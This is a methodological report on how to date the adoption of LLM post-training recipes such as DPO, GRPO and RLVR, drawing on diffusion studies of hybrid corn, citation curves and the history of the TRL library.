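# Measuring when an AI training recipe counts as adopted

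## What it means for a training recipe to be adopted

Developers train a large language model in two broad phases. The model first learns to predict text, most of it from the web. Developers then turn it into an assistant or a reasoning model, which is called post-training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, counts everything after the first phase as post-training. A training recipe is a reproducible way of training a model that includes an algorithm, the data, the reward source and the order of stages. A recipe can have faults that nobody notices until developers have used it for some time.

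Researchers who want to know how long such faults go unnoticed compute a failure lag, the time between a recipe's adoption date and the discovery of a given failure mode:

failure lag = failure date − adoption date

Any error in the adoption date causes an equal error in the lag. Dating adoption six months too late makes the lag six months too short, however good the records of the failure are. That error hardly matters if the true lag is three years, but it removes most of a lag of eight months.

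No registry records when developers began to use a recipe, so adoption has to be defined. In this report, a recipe's adoption date is the date on which its use meets a stated criterion in a stated population of developers. If either the criterion or the population is missing, we may have the impression that the recipe has caught on, but we can't date its adoption.

### RLHF, PPO, DPO, GRPO and RLVR

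In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The standard pipeline, as *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it, also penalises the language model for moving too far from its starting point.

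Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that early RLHF systems commonly used. It makes an answer more likely if the answer earned more reward than expected, and it limits how much a single update can change the model. To estimate the expected reward, PPO trains another network, the critic, alongside the language model, which takes extra memory and computing time.

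Direct preference optimization (DPO) doesn't use a separate reward model. It trains the language model directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, much as one would train a classifier. DPO takes little compute because the model doesn't have to generate new answers during training, but the developer must have paired preferences.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) limits updates as PPO does, but replaces the critic with a comparison among several of the model's answers to the same prompt. It scores each answer by subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, each right answer scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If the answers are all right or all wrong, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

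Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) bases the reward on a check, such as whether an answer to a math problem matches the known answer or whether code passes a test. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), which kept the RLHF objective but replaced the reward model with a verification function. RLVR specifies where the reward comes from but leaves the choice of algorithm open, which matters when dating its adoption.

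### The events that people call adoption

A method on its way into general use passes through several events, and writers on machine learning use the word "adopt" for most of them:

1. Publication. Somebody describes the method in public.
2. Usable code. People outside the original team can run it without writing it from scratch.
3. First trial. A developer trains a model with it, perhaps a small one, and perhaps throws the model away.
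4. First use in a released model.
5. Use by a given share of developers.
6. Default practice. Developers use it unless they have a reason not to.

In *Hybrid Corn*, Griliches (1957) studied how American farmers switched from ordinary corn to hybrid seed. The idea of crossing inbred lines to raise yields dates from 1908. A breeding scheme that made the seed practical to produce followed in 1918, and the first sale in Iowa came in 1924. The Iowa experiment station began distributing its hybrids in commercial quantities in 1933. Iowa farmers planted 6 per cent of their corn acreage with hybrid seed in 1935 and 90 per cent in 1940. One could therefore defend any date from 1924 to 1940 as the year Iowa adopted hybrid corn, and that choice alone could put a study of how long a defect in the seed went unnoticed off by up to sixteen years.

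Trying a practice also differs from adopting it, even for one person. Beal and Rogers (1960), in *The Adoption of Two Farm Practices in a Central Iowa Community*, interviewed 148 farmers in 1955 about a new weed spray and about antibiotic feed for hogs. They defined adoption as continued use, so a farmer had adopted the spray once he was satisfied with it and meant to keep using it. By 1949, 74 per cent of the farmers who eventually adopted the spray had heard of it, 51 per cent had tried it and 40 per cent had adopted it. The share reached half in 1948 for awareness, 1949 for trial and 1950 for adoption. On average, a farmer adopted the spray 2.06 years after first hearing of it, and about a year and a half of that passed before he tried it.

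Papers on language models seldom draw such distinctions. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) adopts DAPO, a refinement of GRPO, as the main baseline in its experiments, which is a first trial or little more. *MM-Doc-R1* (2026) calls PPO the most widely adopted reinforcement learning method for language models and says GRPO is becoming more popular, while *SPS* (2026), from the same month, already ranks GRPO among the most widely used. Neither paper specifies a date or population for its claim, so the two may not disagree. When *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO* (2026) describes GRPO as "a standard baseline" for reasoning-oriented training, it probably means that researchers compare their own methods with GRPO, which doesn't show whether companies train their products with it.

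The event from which to measure a failure lag depends on the lag's purpose. If the concern is public exposure to a faulty recipe, the lag should start with the first released model, since discarded trials expose nobody outside the developer. If the lag is meant to show how quickly a field notices its own mistakes, one company's first release is too early, because hardly anyone is yet in a position to notice. Use by some share of developers is a better starting point for that purpose, but it requires specifying the share and which developers count.

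### Which developers, and what they have adopted

The adopter population is the set of developers or models among which one counts use. The date when adoption appears to start can depend on which population is chosen. By the criterion Griliches used, explained below, hybrid corn got its start in Iowa in about 1936 and in Georgia in about 1948. Breeders had to develop hybrids separately for each locality, and good ones for the South did not exist until the mid-1940s, so the later start there was not simply due to slow farmers. Griliches therefore insisted on separating the lag in availability from the lag in acceptance. The same caution applies to a developer that takes up a training method late because no code suited to its models or hardware existed earlier.

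The size of the population also affects the adoption date. In a hypothetical population of eight frontier labs, the first lab to use a recipe makes up 12.5 per cent of the total, so a 10 per cent criterion is met as soon as any lab uses it. The date then depends on a single company and its disclosure delay, the time between its first use of the recipe and the first public evidence of that use. If the population is instead all public checkpoints, the saved sets of model weights that developers upload for others to download, no single upload has much effect on the date. But because each upload counts equally, a hobbyist who uses a script to upload many checkpoints may count for more than a large company.

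Even within a fixed population, adoption can be counted in different units. Griliches counted acres. His curves would have started earlier if he had counted farmers who had planted any hybrid seed, because almost no farmer planted his whole corn acreage with it the first time, as *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches, 1960) notes. Similarly, a lab that tries GRPO on one small mathematics model is an adopter if we count labs, but adds very little to the total if we count models or computing time.

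A measure of adoption must specify whether it counts an algorithm, a particular variant of it or a whole recipe, since the three may have different adoption dates. For example, people often mention GRPO and RLVR together, but a developer can adopt either one alone. *Demystifying Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) traces GRPO to the DeepSeekMath paper and its popularity largely to a later model, DeepSeek-R1, but credits RLVR to Lambert and colleagues, the team behind *Tulu 3*. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) treats both PPO and GRPO as common algorithms for RLVR, so a developer who runs PPO with a test suite as the judge has adopted RLVR without GRPO. GRPO can also be used without RLVR, because the scores it averages can come from a learned reward model instead of a verifier.

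RLVR was also in use before it had a name. *Tulu 3* acknowledges earlier work that did the same for mathematics alone, and *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2022 paper for training against rule-based feedback. A search for the term will miss this earlier work. Whether the work should count depends on how the recipe is defined, so the definition has to come before the search. If the recipe is reward from an automatic check, as one stage in the training of a general assistant, then *Tulu 3* has a good claim to being the first, since it describes the extension to general assistants as its own contribution. If the recipe is any reinforcement learning of a language model against an automatic check, it began at least two years earlier.

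Variants also make adoption harder to count. *The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026) trains with "GRPO with dynamic sampling", which discards prompts whose answers all earned the same reward. The formula for GRPO in *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* includes a penalty for departing from a reference model, while the formulas in *SPS* and *Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* omit this penalty. All of these methods are called GRPO. Excluding every variant would leave very few users of GRPO, but including them all could make every user of GRPO count as a user of PPO, because GRPO is itself a variant of PPO.

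Griliches faced the same difficulty and counted acreage under any hybrid, even though breeders kept replacing their hybrids with better ones. This suited his purpose, which was to explain how a method of breeding spread. A failure lag should run from the adoption of whichever part of the recipe causes the fault. If the fault comes from dividing by the group's standard deviation, that part is found only in the variants that do so. If it comes from tests the model can pass without solving the task, the relevant adoption is that of RLVR, under any algorithm.

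### Dating by a threshold

Once the population and the unit are settled, use over time usually traces an S: slow at first, then fast, then slow again as few are left to convert. Griliches summarised such data with the logistic curve,

P(t) = K / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

where P(t) is the share in use at time t, K is the ceiling that the share approaches, b sets how fast it climbs and a places the curve along the time axis. The growth at any moment is proportional both to the share already reached and to the distance left to the ceiling. Griliches claimed little for this form. He called it a summary device, somewhat more sophisticated than an average, and chose it partly because it was easy to fit.

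To find when use reaches a given fraction f of the ceiling, set P(t) equal to fK. The ceiling cancels, which leaves

f = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bt)))

Rearranging and taking logarithms gives ln(f / (1 − f)) = a + bt, and therefore

t = (ln(f / (1 − f)) − a) / b

The logarithm is zero at half the ceiling, so the midpoint falls at −a/b. At a tenth of the ceiling the logarithm is about −2.2, which gives a date of (−2.2 − a)/b. Griliches called this date a region's "origin". The curve approaches zero without reaching it, so it has no starting point, and he conceded that there was no unique way to define one. He took 10 per cent as a sign that hybrids had left the experimental stage and that farmers could buy good ones in commercial quantities. As a check, he used yield-trial records to find the year in which hybrids first clearly beat the older varieties in each area. The two measures ranked the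 areas almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.93, though the yield trials gave dates about two years earlier on average.

Suppose, for example, that use of a recipe reaches half its ceiling 18 months after publication and that b is 0.25 per month, so a is −4.5. Suppose also that someone reports a serious fault in the recipe in month 30.

| Criterion (share of the ceiling) | Adoption date (month) | Failure lag (months) |
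|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.4 | 30.4 |
| 5% | 6.2 | 23.8 |
| 10% | 9.2 | 20.8 |
| 50% | 18.0 | 12.0 |
| 90% | 26.8 | 3.2 |

Moving the criterion from 10 to 90 per cent shifts the adoption date by 17.6 months, with the same data and the same curve. If the fault had come to light in month 20, the strictest criterion would have made the lag negative. The row for 1 per cent has a different problem, as it puts adoption before publication. The curve is an extrapolation far out in its tails, and Griliches discarded observations below 5 and above 95 per cent of the ceiling when he fitted his.

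Griliches also tried thresholds of 1 and 5 per cent, and his results hardly changed. He wanted to explain why some areas started before others, so only the order and spacing of the dates mattered. The slopes varied little between areas compared with the starting points, so a new threshold moved every date by a roughly similar amount. A failure lag depends on the date itself, so it is more sensitive to the threshold. With the slopes he reports, lowering the threshold from 10 to 1 per cent would make Iowa's start about 2.4 years earlier and Georgia's about 4.8. Comparing the lags of several recipes is safer than relying on any single lag, provided that the recipes spread at similar speeds and the researcher uses the same threshold for all of them.

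The ceiling needs as much care as the threshold. Griliches's dissertation sets the criterion at 10 per cent of the acreage that hybrids would eventually occupy, while his 1960 article uses 10 per cent of all corn acreage. These coincide in Iowa, where the ceiling was 100 per cent. In Louisiana, where Griliches put the ceiling at 53 per cent, his fitted curve meets the second criterion about 1.6 years after the first. He could estimate ceilings because the spread was nearly over in most places. Nobody knows the ceiling, K, for a recipe that developers are still taking up, so 10 per cent of K is of little use as a criterion.

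The ceiling can also change. Griliches noted that better hybrids or a better market for corn would raise it. In *Toward a new AI winter*, Roman and Bertolotti (2026) model technological growth with a ceiling for each technology that rises as related technologies develop. The ceiling for RLVR might rise in the same way, as people write more automatic checks and make it usable on more tasks. The logistic curve also never falls, whereas a recipe displaced by a successor will rise and then fall, perhaps without ever reaching the share required by the criterion. A share of all developers in the stated population is cruder than a share of the ceiling, but it can be fixed in advance and is probably the better choice for recent recipes.

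In *Diffusion of Innovations*, the sociologist Everett Rogers (1983) divides the same S-curve into groups of adopters, according to how far their adoption times lie from the average: the first 2.5 per cent are innovators, the next 13.5 per cent early adopters, the next 34 per cent the early majority, the next 34 per cent the late majority, and the last 16 per cent laggards. Rogers says there are no pronounced breaks between these categories, and one cannot compute the average until adoption is more or less complete. Using the start of the early majority as the adoption date therefore means choosing a threshold of 16 per cent, which has no special status among possible thresholds.

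### From use to records of use

Sutch points out in *Adoption of Hybrid Corn* that Griliches took his figures from the Department of Agriculture, whose statistical service had collected data on the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed. Nobody collects equivalent data for training recipes, such as the percentage of language models that developers train with GRPO.

One way to measure adoption is to ask the developers. Most research on the spread of innovations has relied on asking adopters. In a 1968 count, Rogers found that about 88 per cent of 1,084 empirical publications rested on a single survey. He thought recall was a weak basis for measuring a variable as important as time. The answers of hog farmers in central Iowa support his view. Most feed companies were selling antibiotic feed by 1949, yet 14 of the 105 adopters dated their adoption to 1948 or earlier, and one remembered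 hearing of the feed in 1941. A few may really have adopted that early, but the 1941 date looks like a memory error. Engineers at an AI company would have a shorter period to remember, but they would often be obliged to keep the information confidential.

One remedy Rogers recommends is to use archival records made at the time. In one study of a new drug, researchers compared what doctors remembered with the prescriptions on file at drugstores. The closest equivalent for training recipes is a set of proxies, which are public records that exist for other reasons but provide evidence of use, some of it more direct than the rest. Five proxies are available, and each gives the date of a different event.

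| Proxy | Event it records |
|---|---|
| Citations of the paper | Another author mentions the method, with or without training anything |
| Support in a training library | Maintainers release code that outsiders can run |
| Public checkpoints | Somebody uploads a model and labels it with the method |
| Model reports | A developer describes the method as part of how it built a particular model |
| Statements by frontier labs | A company that keeps its training private acknowledges the method |

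## Citation curves

A citation curve plots how many papers cite a given paper in each month or year after its publication. Citation data are free and dated, and they cover nearly every method that has a paper, so researchers often start with them when studying how a technique spread. To get an adoption date from the data, a researcher has to make several choices, each of which can move the date by months.

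### Building the curve

Plotting a citation curve requires choosing a paper to represent the recipe, and the best choice isn't always the paper that introduced the idea. In *Innovation adoption*, Zhai, Ding and Zhang (2021) traced the spread of support vector machines, a standard way of sorting data into classes, through a 1998 tutorial because later authors tended to cite it instead of the original 1992 paper. Their curve therefore can't show any use of the method between 1992 and 1998. GRPO has the same problem, since authors can credit either the paper that introduced it or the later model that made it popular. It is safer to collect every paper that cites either one and count each paper once.

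The citing papers come from a database, usually Semantic Scholar, which indexes over 200 million papers, or OpenAlex, which covers over 240 million works. Citation counts differ between databases. For latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a method for finding the topics in a collection of documents, Zhai and colleagues found 10,938 citations from 2003 to 2019 in Web of Science, 16,720 in Scopus and 19,858 in Microsoft Academic Graph. Even Microsoft Academic Graph lacked 28 per cent of the citations in Scopus. An adoption date defined as the month of the thousandth citation therefore depends on the database. Citing papers as a share of the field's papers depend on it less, provided that both counts come from the same database, because some of the gaps cancel.

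Retrieval can also fail without warning. Trišović, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier*, at first found no annotated references for 62 per cent of open-access papers in Semantic Scholar. They traced the gap to a bug that sporadically dropped results from requests for 200 or more papers at a time. OpenAlex's metadata has gaps and inconsistencies, and Borrego and Urbano (2025), in *OpenAlex*, recommend cleaning it intensively before use.

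Each citing paper then needs a date, and the unit of time affects the result. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, plotted the use of language models in scientific papers by year and by month. The average peak came 43 months after a model's release in the yearly data and 37.9 months after release in the monthly data. Trišović regards the two figures as consistent, which is fair for lifespans of several years, but a five-month gap is more than half of an eight-month failure lag.

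The newest part of a curve is the least reliable, because records reach the databases late. *Preprints Without Curation Are Increasingly Cited by Journals* (2026) describes its OpenAlex snapshot from 1 May as likely to hold most records only up to the end of 2024, since publishers and data harvesters take several months to deliver them. The last few months of any curve will therefore be too low, and a method that is still gaining users can look as if it has peaked. Trišović used a February 2026 snapshot and dropped all citations from that year.

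In a growing field, a method can gain citations while the share of papers citing it stays the same. The usual remedy is to divide the number of citing papers by the number of all papers in the field over the same period. The table shows a hypothetical recipe in a field that grows by about a quarter every three months. In this example, 20 per cent of the citing papers used the recipe at first, and 40 per cent did by the end.

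| Quarter | Papers in the field | Papers citing | Papers using | Share citing | Share using |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 5 | 1 | 1.3% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 20 | 5 | 4.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 650 | 60 | 18 | 9.2% | 2.8% |
| 4 | 800 | 120 | 42 | 15.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | 1,000 | 180 | 72 | 18.0% | 7.2% |
| 6 | 1,250 | 200 | 80 | 16.0% | 6.4% |

The number of citing papers is still rising in quarter 6, but their share of the field's papers peaked in quarter 5. If the threshold for adoption is 5 per cent of the field's papers, the recipe counts as adopted in quarter 3 based on all citing papers and in quarter 4 based only on those that used it. If the threshold is 10 per cent, the recipe counts as adopted in quarter 4 based on all citing papers, but the papers that used it never reach the threshold.

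The result also depends on how the field is defined. Trišović and colleagues estimate that in 2024 about 1.5 per cent of all scientific publications used or customised a foundation model, a large pretrained model that others can adapt to their own tasks. In computer science the figure was 19 per cent and in linguistics 38 per cent. With a 10 per cent threshold, foundation models would therefore count as adopted in both fields by the end of 2024, but not in science as a whole. For a training recipe, the natural denominator is the number of papers that post-train a language model. No database has a category for these papers, so researchers have to find them by searching the text, which introduces errors.

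Instead of a threshold, one can use a turning point such as the peak. This avoids choosing a percentage, but nobody can identify a peak until the decline has begun. The peak is also ambiguous. If every citing paper comes from a new adopter, the yearly count measures the rate of adoption, and roughly half of the eventual adopters have adopted the method by the peak. If the same groups use the method in paper after paper, the yearly count is closer to Griliches's acreage, a measure of current use, and the midpoint of adoption came well before the peak. Counting each author or research group only once, at its first citing paper, would settle which of the two the curve shows.

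### Why a citation is not a use

Authors cite a method because they used it, but also to give background, to compare it with their own, to criticise it or to satisfy a reviewer. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of studies on citing behaviour, concludes that scholars cite for non-scientific as well as scientific reasons. *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020) summarises a study of 3,500 citations in computational linguistics, in which use was the most common of the classified purposes but accounted for only 14.7 per cent, followed by criticism.

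Trişović and colleagues measured the gap between citation and use for foundation models. They gathered 522,248 papers that cite at least one of 1,629 models released by 2024 and extracted 1.4 million citations, each with three sentences of context. A language model sorted these into background mentions, use of an unmodified model, and customisation, such as further training on the authors' own data. Over the previous five years, counting citations overstated adoption by 160 per cent, which means 260 papers cited a model for every 100 that used one.

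Published figures suggest that adopters have become a larger share of the papers that cite foundation models. In 2016, 0.06 per cent of publications adopted a foundation model and another 0.19 per cent cited one only as background, so about a quarter of the citing papers were adopters. By 2024 the shares were 1.5 and 2.5 per cent, and adopters made up nearly two-fifths. If the proportion had stayed constant, the citation and use curves would have the same shape, and a date read off as a fraction of the peak would be about the same on either. The figures pool hundreds of models, and a single method may behave differently. If it follows the same pattern, its citations reach a given fraction of their peak before its use does, so the citation curve gives too early a date.

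### Curves for 62 language models

Trišović (2026) drew a separate curve for each of 62 language models. The models came from 54 papers, and Semantic Scholar listed 108,514 papers that cited those papers. Trišović classified 22,504 of the citing papers, about 21 per cent, as adopters, meaning that they used the model as part of the method that produced a scientific result, for example to classify documents or simulate people. Using the model only to polish a paper's prose did not count.

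The classifier was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. It received the citing sentence with its context and an instruction to pretend to be the paper's author. It then classified the citation as background only, use of the cited model without changing its weights, or further training of that model. On a sample that people had labelled, it had a false positive rate of 6.0 per cent and found 57.6 per cent of the sentences that described adoption.

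Even a low rate of false positives matters here, because one positive sentence was enough to count a paper as an adopter. If errors are independent, a paper with ten background sentences has a 46 per cent chance of at least one false positive. Trišović therefore labelled further samples by hand, used them to estimate how many papers the classifier had wrongly counted, and lowered the totals accordingly. The classifier also misses 42 per cent of papers that mention their use of a model in just one sentence, but only about 8 per cent of those with three such sentences.

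Trišović accepts the low recall because the study scales each curve to its own peak, and missing a fixed fraction of uses lowers a curve without changing its shape. This works only if the classifier misses the same fraction however old the model is. Authors may well write less about a model once it is well known, and then the classifier would miss more of the late uses and the peak would appear too early. Scaling doesn't correct for missed uses when the criterion is absolute, such as the fiftieth adopting paper, so they make the adoption date too late.

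To find each peak, Trišović fitted a quadratic to the scaled yearly counts,

c(τ) = β₀ + β₁τ + β₂τ²

where τ is the model's age in years. If β₂ is negative the curve has the shape of an upside-down U, with its peak at −β₁/(2β₂). Of the 62 models, 57 had such a curve with a peak inside the observed period. The others were still rising or had no interior peak, and Trišović left them out of the estimates of timing. As a check, straight lines fitted separately to the years before and after the pooled peak sloped up and down respectively, though the evidence for the decline was weaker (p = 0.036).

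| Release year | Average time from release to peak |
|---|---|
| 2019 | 4.0 years |
| 2020 | 3.4 years |
| 2021 | 2.9 years |
| 2022 | 2.0 years |
| 2023 | 1.5 years |

Across the 57 models, time to peak use was 27 per cent shorter with each later year of release, and use stayed above half its peak for 23 per cent less time.

Part of the shortening may come from the length of the record. The data end in 2025, too early to show a 2023 model peaking after four years, and the estimate leaves out models that were still rising. The 19 models from 2023 that it includes, a third of the total, have only three yearly points each, and a quadratic can fit any three yearly points exactly. When Trišović required at least four years of possible observation, the estimated shortening fell from 27 to 18 per cent a year. It remained highly significant, so the shortening is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

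Failure lags can be compared safely only between recipes that spread at similar speeds. If recipes have sped up as language models seem to have, an adoption date set at the citation peak will fall four years after publication for an old recipe and eighteen months after for a recent one. The recent recipe's lag would then look longer, even if researchers found both recipes' faults equally soon after publication.

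### From models to techniques

These results may not carry over to training recipes, because Trišović deliberately excluded techniques. The sample leaves out attention variants, model compression methods and training software, reasoning that scientists cite these as techniques and do not adopt them as research tools. The same rule would exclude DPO and GRPO. The classifier's three answers also depend on what a paper's authors did with a model's weights, whereas for a recipe the question would be whether they trained anything with it. For example, a sentence about evaluating a model that someone else trained with GRPO describes use of the model but not of the recipe. GPT-4.1-mini's error rates on that distinction are unknown.

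The closest evidence for techniques comes from Wang, Xiang and Zhang (2026), in *Exploring Motivations for Algorithm Mention in the Domain of Natural Language Processing*. They took papers from the main conference in computational linguistics between 1979 and 2020 and found 107,554 sentences that name an algorithm. Annotators sorted about 6,300 of them into four classes: description, plain use, comparison with other algorithms, and improvement. Wang and colleagues then trained several classifiers, the best of which reached an F1 score of about 0.75, averaged over the four classes. (F1 combines the share of a classifier's positives that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.)

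That accuracy is close to the 0.78 Trišović reports for models, so separating use from mention looks feasible for techniques too, though the tasks differ. The classifier's mistakes show where it would be hard. It labelled a sentence as a use when the sentence only described support vector machines as well suited to a certain kind of problem, and it mistook a comparison of two versions of logistic regression for plain use. The corpus also ends in 2020, before DPO or GRPO existed.

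Only 24 per cent of the sentences in that corpus merely described an algorithm. This is compatible with the low share of adopters among papers that cite language models, because Wang and colleagues counted sentences, and an author who runs an algorithm will name it repeatedly. They also counted algorithms that authors named without citing. *Using the Full-text Content of Academic Articles* (2020) recommends counting the articles that name an algorithm, because citation counts miss authors who name it without a reference. For a recipe with a distinctive name, a full-text search is a useful check on the citation curve.

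Zhai and colleagues used a much looser definition. They followed seven algorithms, including LDA, support vector machines and Word2Vec, and treated every citation as an adoption and every author of a citing paper as an adopter. They also included papers that cite a citing paper, so an author who cited a survey that cites LDA in passing counted as an adopter of LDA. By 2018, LDA had 17,371 direct citations and 158,638 indirect ones, from a total of 244,610 authors.

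To find out how adopters had learned of each algorithm, Zhai and colleagues gave each author an adoption date, the date of the author's first citing paper. If a co-author had an earlier date, they assumed that the author had learned of the algorithm from the earliest such co-author, and otherwise from the literature. Learning from the literature dominated at first, and learning from collaborators later caught up or overtook it. At each step fewer than 10 per cent of adopters passed the algorithm on, each to about five others. Giving each author a single adoption date would also suit a study of recipes, because it stops a prolific group from being counted many times.

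The S-curves that Zhai and colleagues report for all seven algorithms are weak evidence of adoption. A running total of anything that rises and then fades looks like an S, whether people are using a method or arguing about it. Yearly citations for Word2Vec and GloVe, two ways of representing words, were still climbing steeply, so their curves had not yet reached the upper bend of the S.

### Which way the errors push

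Papers that criticise a method or mention it as background inflate the count, so a date set by a citation threshold comes too early. Running a method as a baseline is at least a trial, but authors may keep doing so long after they stop choosing the method for their own work. These later comparisons delay the peak in citations and hide the method's decline. Wang and colleagues found that between 2007 and 2014 a growing share of the papers that named support vector machines did so only to use them or only to compare them with something else. They suspect that the method had become a benchmark for newer ones.

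Authors sometimes stop citing a method once it becomes familiar enough, which the sociologist Robert Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". Meng, Varol and Barabási (2023), in *Hidden Citations Obscure True Impact in Science*, measured this by looking for papers that use a phrase pointing unambiguously to one discovery but do not cite the work behind it. They estimate that across 343 physics topics, these hidden citations were on average about as common as explicit ones, though they call the estimate for individual papers provisional. They found the same pattern in computer science, including in deep reinforcement learning, a fairly recent topic.

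The share of papers that cite the original when they mention a topic fell by about 20 per cent over 20 years. At that pace, the effect on a recipe two or three years old would be slight. However, Meng and colleagues also found that authors were less likely to cite a discovery the more people discussed it, and a popular recipe can attract a lot of discussion in its first year. Missing citations make a recipe reach an absolute threshold later. If the losses grow with time, they also make the peak appear earlier, along with any date defined as a fraction of the peak. Many papers that omit the original cite a review or an extension instead, so including the standard reviews in the search recovers some of them but also adds papers that cite the reviews for other reasons.

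Citation curves give late dates for recipes that first appear as code or in a blog post. Keller Jordan and collaborators released the optimizer Muon, a rule for updating a model's weights during training, as code in October 2024 and explained it in a blog post that December. In February 2025, the Chinese developer Moonshot AI published the first paper on training large language models with Muon at scale. A curve based on that paper would start four months after the code was public, with a paper that already used Muon. Citations of the blog post would help only if the database has a record for it. Many foundation models also first appeared in blog posts or software repositories, and Trišović and colleagues could link citations only to models that had a paper.

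Publication delay also makes the adoption date too late. An author who trains a model in January and posts the paper in June is counted as a user from June, or perhaps a year after that in a database that keeps only the date of the journal version. Using the date of the earliest preprint reduces the delay but still leaves the months spent on experiments and writing. Trišović and colleagues found that the foundation models scientists adopted were on average 3.3 years old in linguistics and 6.0 in physics. Slow publication and a preference for established models both contribute to these ages, but the ages alone don't show how much each contributes.

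The people who write papers also do not train most of the models in wide use, so a citation curve is only a proxy for adoption at frontier labs. The curve is late if labs used a recipe before academics took it up. If a recipe appeals to academics because it needs little computing power, the curve may show an adoption that never happened in the labs. The two groups can work at very different scales. In 2024 the average foundation model that developers built was 6.9 times as large as the average one that scientists used.

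### What speaks for the proxy

Citations are public and dated, so anyone can check them, unlike an engineer's recollection or a company's announcement. A researcher can also apply the same rule to DPO, GRPO and any later method that has a paper. Errors that affect two methods equally cancel when the researcher subtracts one adoption date from the other. For example, if publication delay is five months for both, the gap between their adoption dates is unchanged. Citation curves are therefore more reliable for the order in which methods caught on, and the rough interval between them, than for any single date.

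A researcher has to state the database, the snapshot date, the papers that represent the recipe, the denominator and the threshold so that others can recompute the adoption date. This information is enough to repeat a simple citation count. Counts of actual use are harder to repeat because publishers restrict access to many full texts and a company can change or withdraw the language model used for classification. One sensible compromise is to publish both curves and the hand-labelled sentences, so that others can test a different classifier on those sentences.

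## Integration into training libraries

Many developers train models with other people's code. A training library collects such code, so that a developer can run DPO or GRPO by choosing a trainer, a ready-made program for one method, and supplying a model and data. Maintainers of public libraries usually keep them on GitHub, which records the date and author of every change. A researcher can therefore find the minute a method entered a library, which is more precise than any citation curve allows. However, adding a method to a library produces several dates, and most of them record what the maintainers did, whereas a failure lag depends on what the users did.

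The main example is TRL (Transformers Reinforcement Learning), a library which Hugging Face maintains. Its first recorded change is more than six years old, and it has included PPO, DPO and GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026), the post announcing version 1.0, reports more than 75 post-training methods in the library. The announcement's date is slightly uncertain, because the post gives 31 March 2026 but the front page of the documentation, Hugging Face's *TRL*, lists it under 27 March.

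### From request to release

A method often first appears in a library's GitHub repository as an issue, a public request to add it. An issue shows that at least one person wanted the method, and the replies give a rough idea of how many others did. Somebody then writes the code and submits it as a pull request, a proposed change that the maintainers review.

A pull request is weaker evidence of demand because its author may be the method's inventor, who wants other people to use it. For KTO (Kahneman-Tversky optimization), which trains on single answers labelled good or bad, Hugging Face's *KTO Trainer* credits the original code to four people. None of them wrote the KTO paper, but three are among TRL's listed authors. The trainer shows that the maintainers expected people to want KTO, but not that many people had asked for it.

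If the maintainers approve a pull request, they merge it into the library's main code, and anyone can then install the method directly from GitHub. For example, the description of Hugging Face's TRL library on the Python Package Index (PyPI), the site from which Python programmers install most of their packages, gives a command for people who want features before an official release. Users who install from PyPI have to wait until the maintainers upload the next tagged, or numbered, release.

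GitHub numbers issues and pull requests in the order people open them, so the numbers show some of the delay before a release. Hugging Face's release notes announcing the DPO trainer list its pull request as number 416, alongside four fixes and clean-ups numbered from 528 to 570. The maintainers had evidently merged the trainer and started fixing it before they released it. A method can also miss a release. Hugging Face's *New Trainer*, the notes for version 0.8.0, include pull request 1453, which made the release. The pull request for contrastive preference optimization (CPO), another way of training on preferences, was opened earlier, as number 1382, but CPO first appears in the notes for a later version, Hugging Face's *ORPO Trainer & Vision LLMs support for SFTTrainer, KTO fixes*.

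Documentation makes a method available to people who don't read source code. Its date needs checking too, because Hugging Face also publishes documentation for the main branch, which can describe features not yet in any release.

| Event | What its date shows |
|---|---|
| Issue | Demand from at least one person |
| Pull request | Somebody's willingness to write the code |
| Merge | Availability to people who install from GitHub |
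| Tagged release | Availability to people who install from PyPI |
| Documentation | Availability to people who don't read source code |
| Stable support | The maintainers' judgement that use justifies the upkeep |
| Demotion or removal | The maintainers' judgement that it doesn't |

None of these dates shows that anyone trained a model. For example, early on the maintainers added a common interface for "judges", programs that evaluate a model's outputs. The interface's code is still in the library, though the maintainers now say that it "was never really used".

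The merge date is the earliest that developers who depend on TRL could have used a method through the library. In Griliches's terms, the merge ends their lag in availability and starts their lag in acceptance. The method's inventors, and anyone else who wrote the code independently, could have used it earlier.

### Stable and experimental methods

Since version 1.0, TRL has had a stable part and an experimental part. Trainers in the stable part follow semantic versioning, under which only a new major version may break users' code. Hugging Face's *Experimental* warns that anything in the experimental part may change or disappear in any release. The maintainers may also leave its bugs unfixed.

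The same page describes how new methods are added. A contributor first builds a prototype outside the main repository and moves it into the experimental part once it is ready for early users. The contributor then adds tests, a short document and a demonstration. The maintainers promote the method when its interface has proved stable and users have clearly shown interest in it or adopted it.

The maintainers deliberately make it easy to add methods to the experimental part. They argue in the 1.0 post that TRL would become irrelevant within months if they refused immature methods, and that putting every method in the stable part would keep breaking the projects that depend on it. Inclusion there therefore shows little more than that somebody wrote the code and the maintainers thought it worth trying. In June 2026 the documentation listed 16 trainers, of which only five were stable: those for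 supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), reward models, DPO, GRPO and its close relative RLOO.

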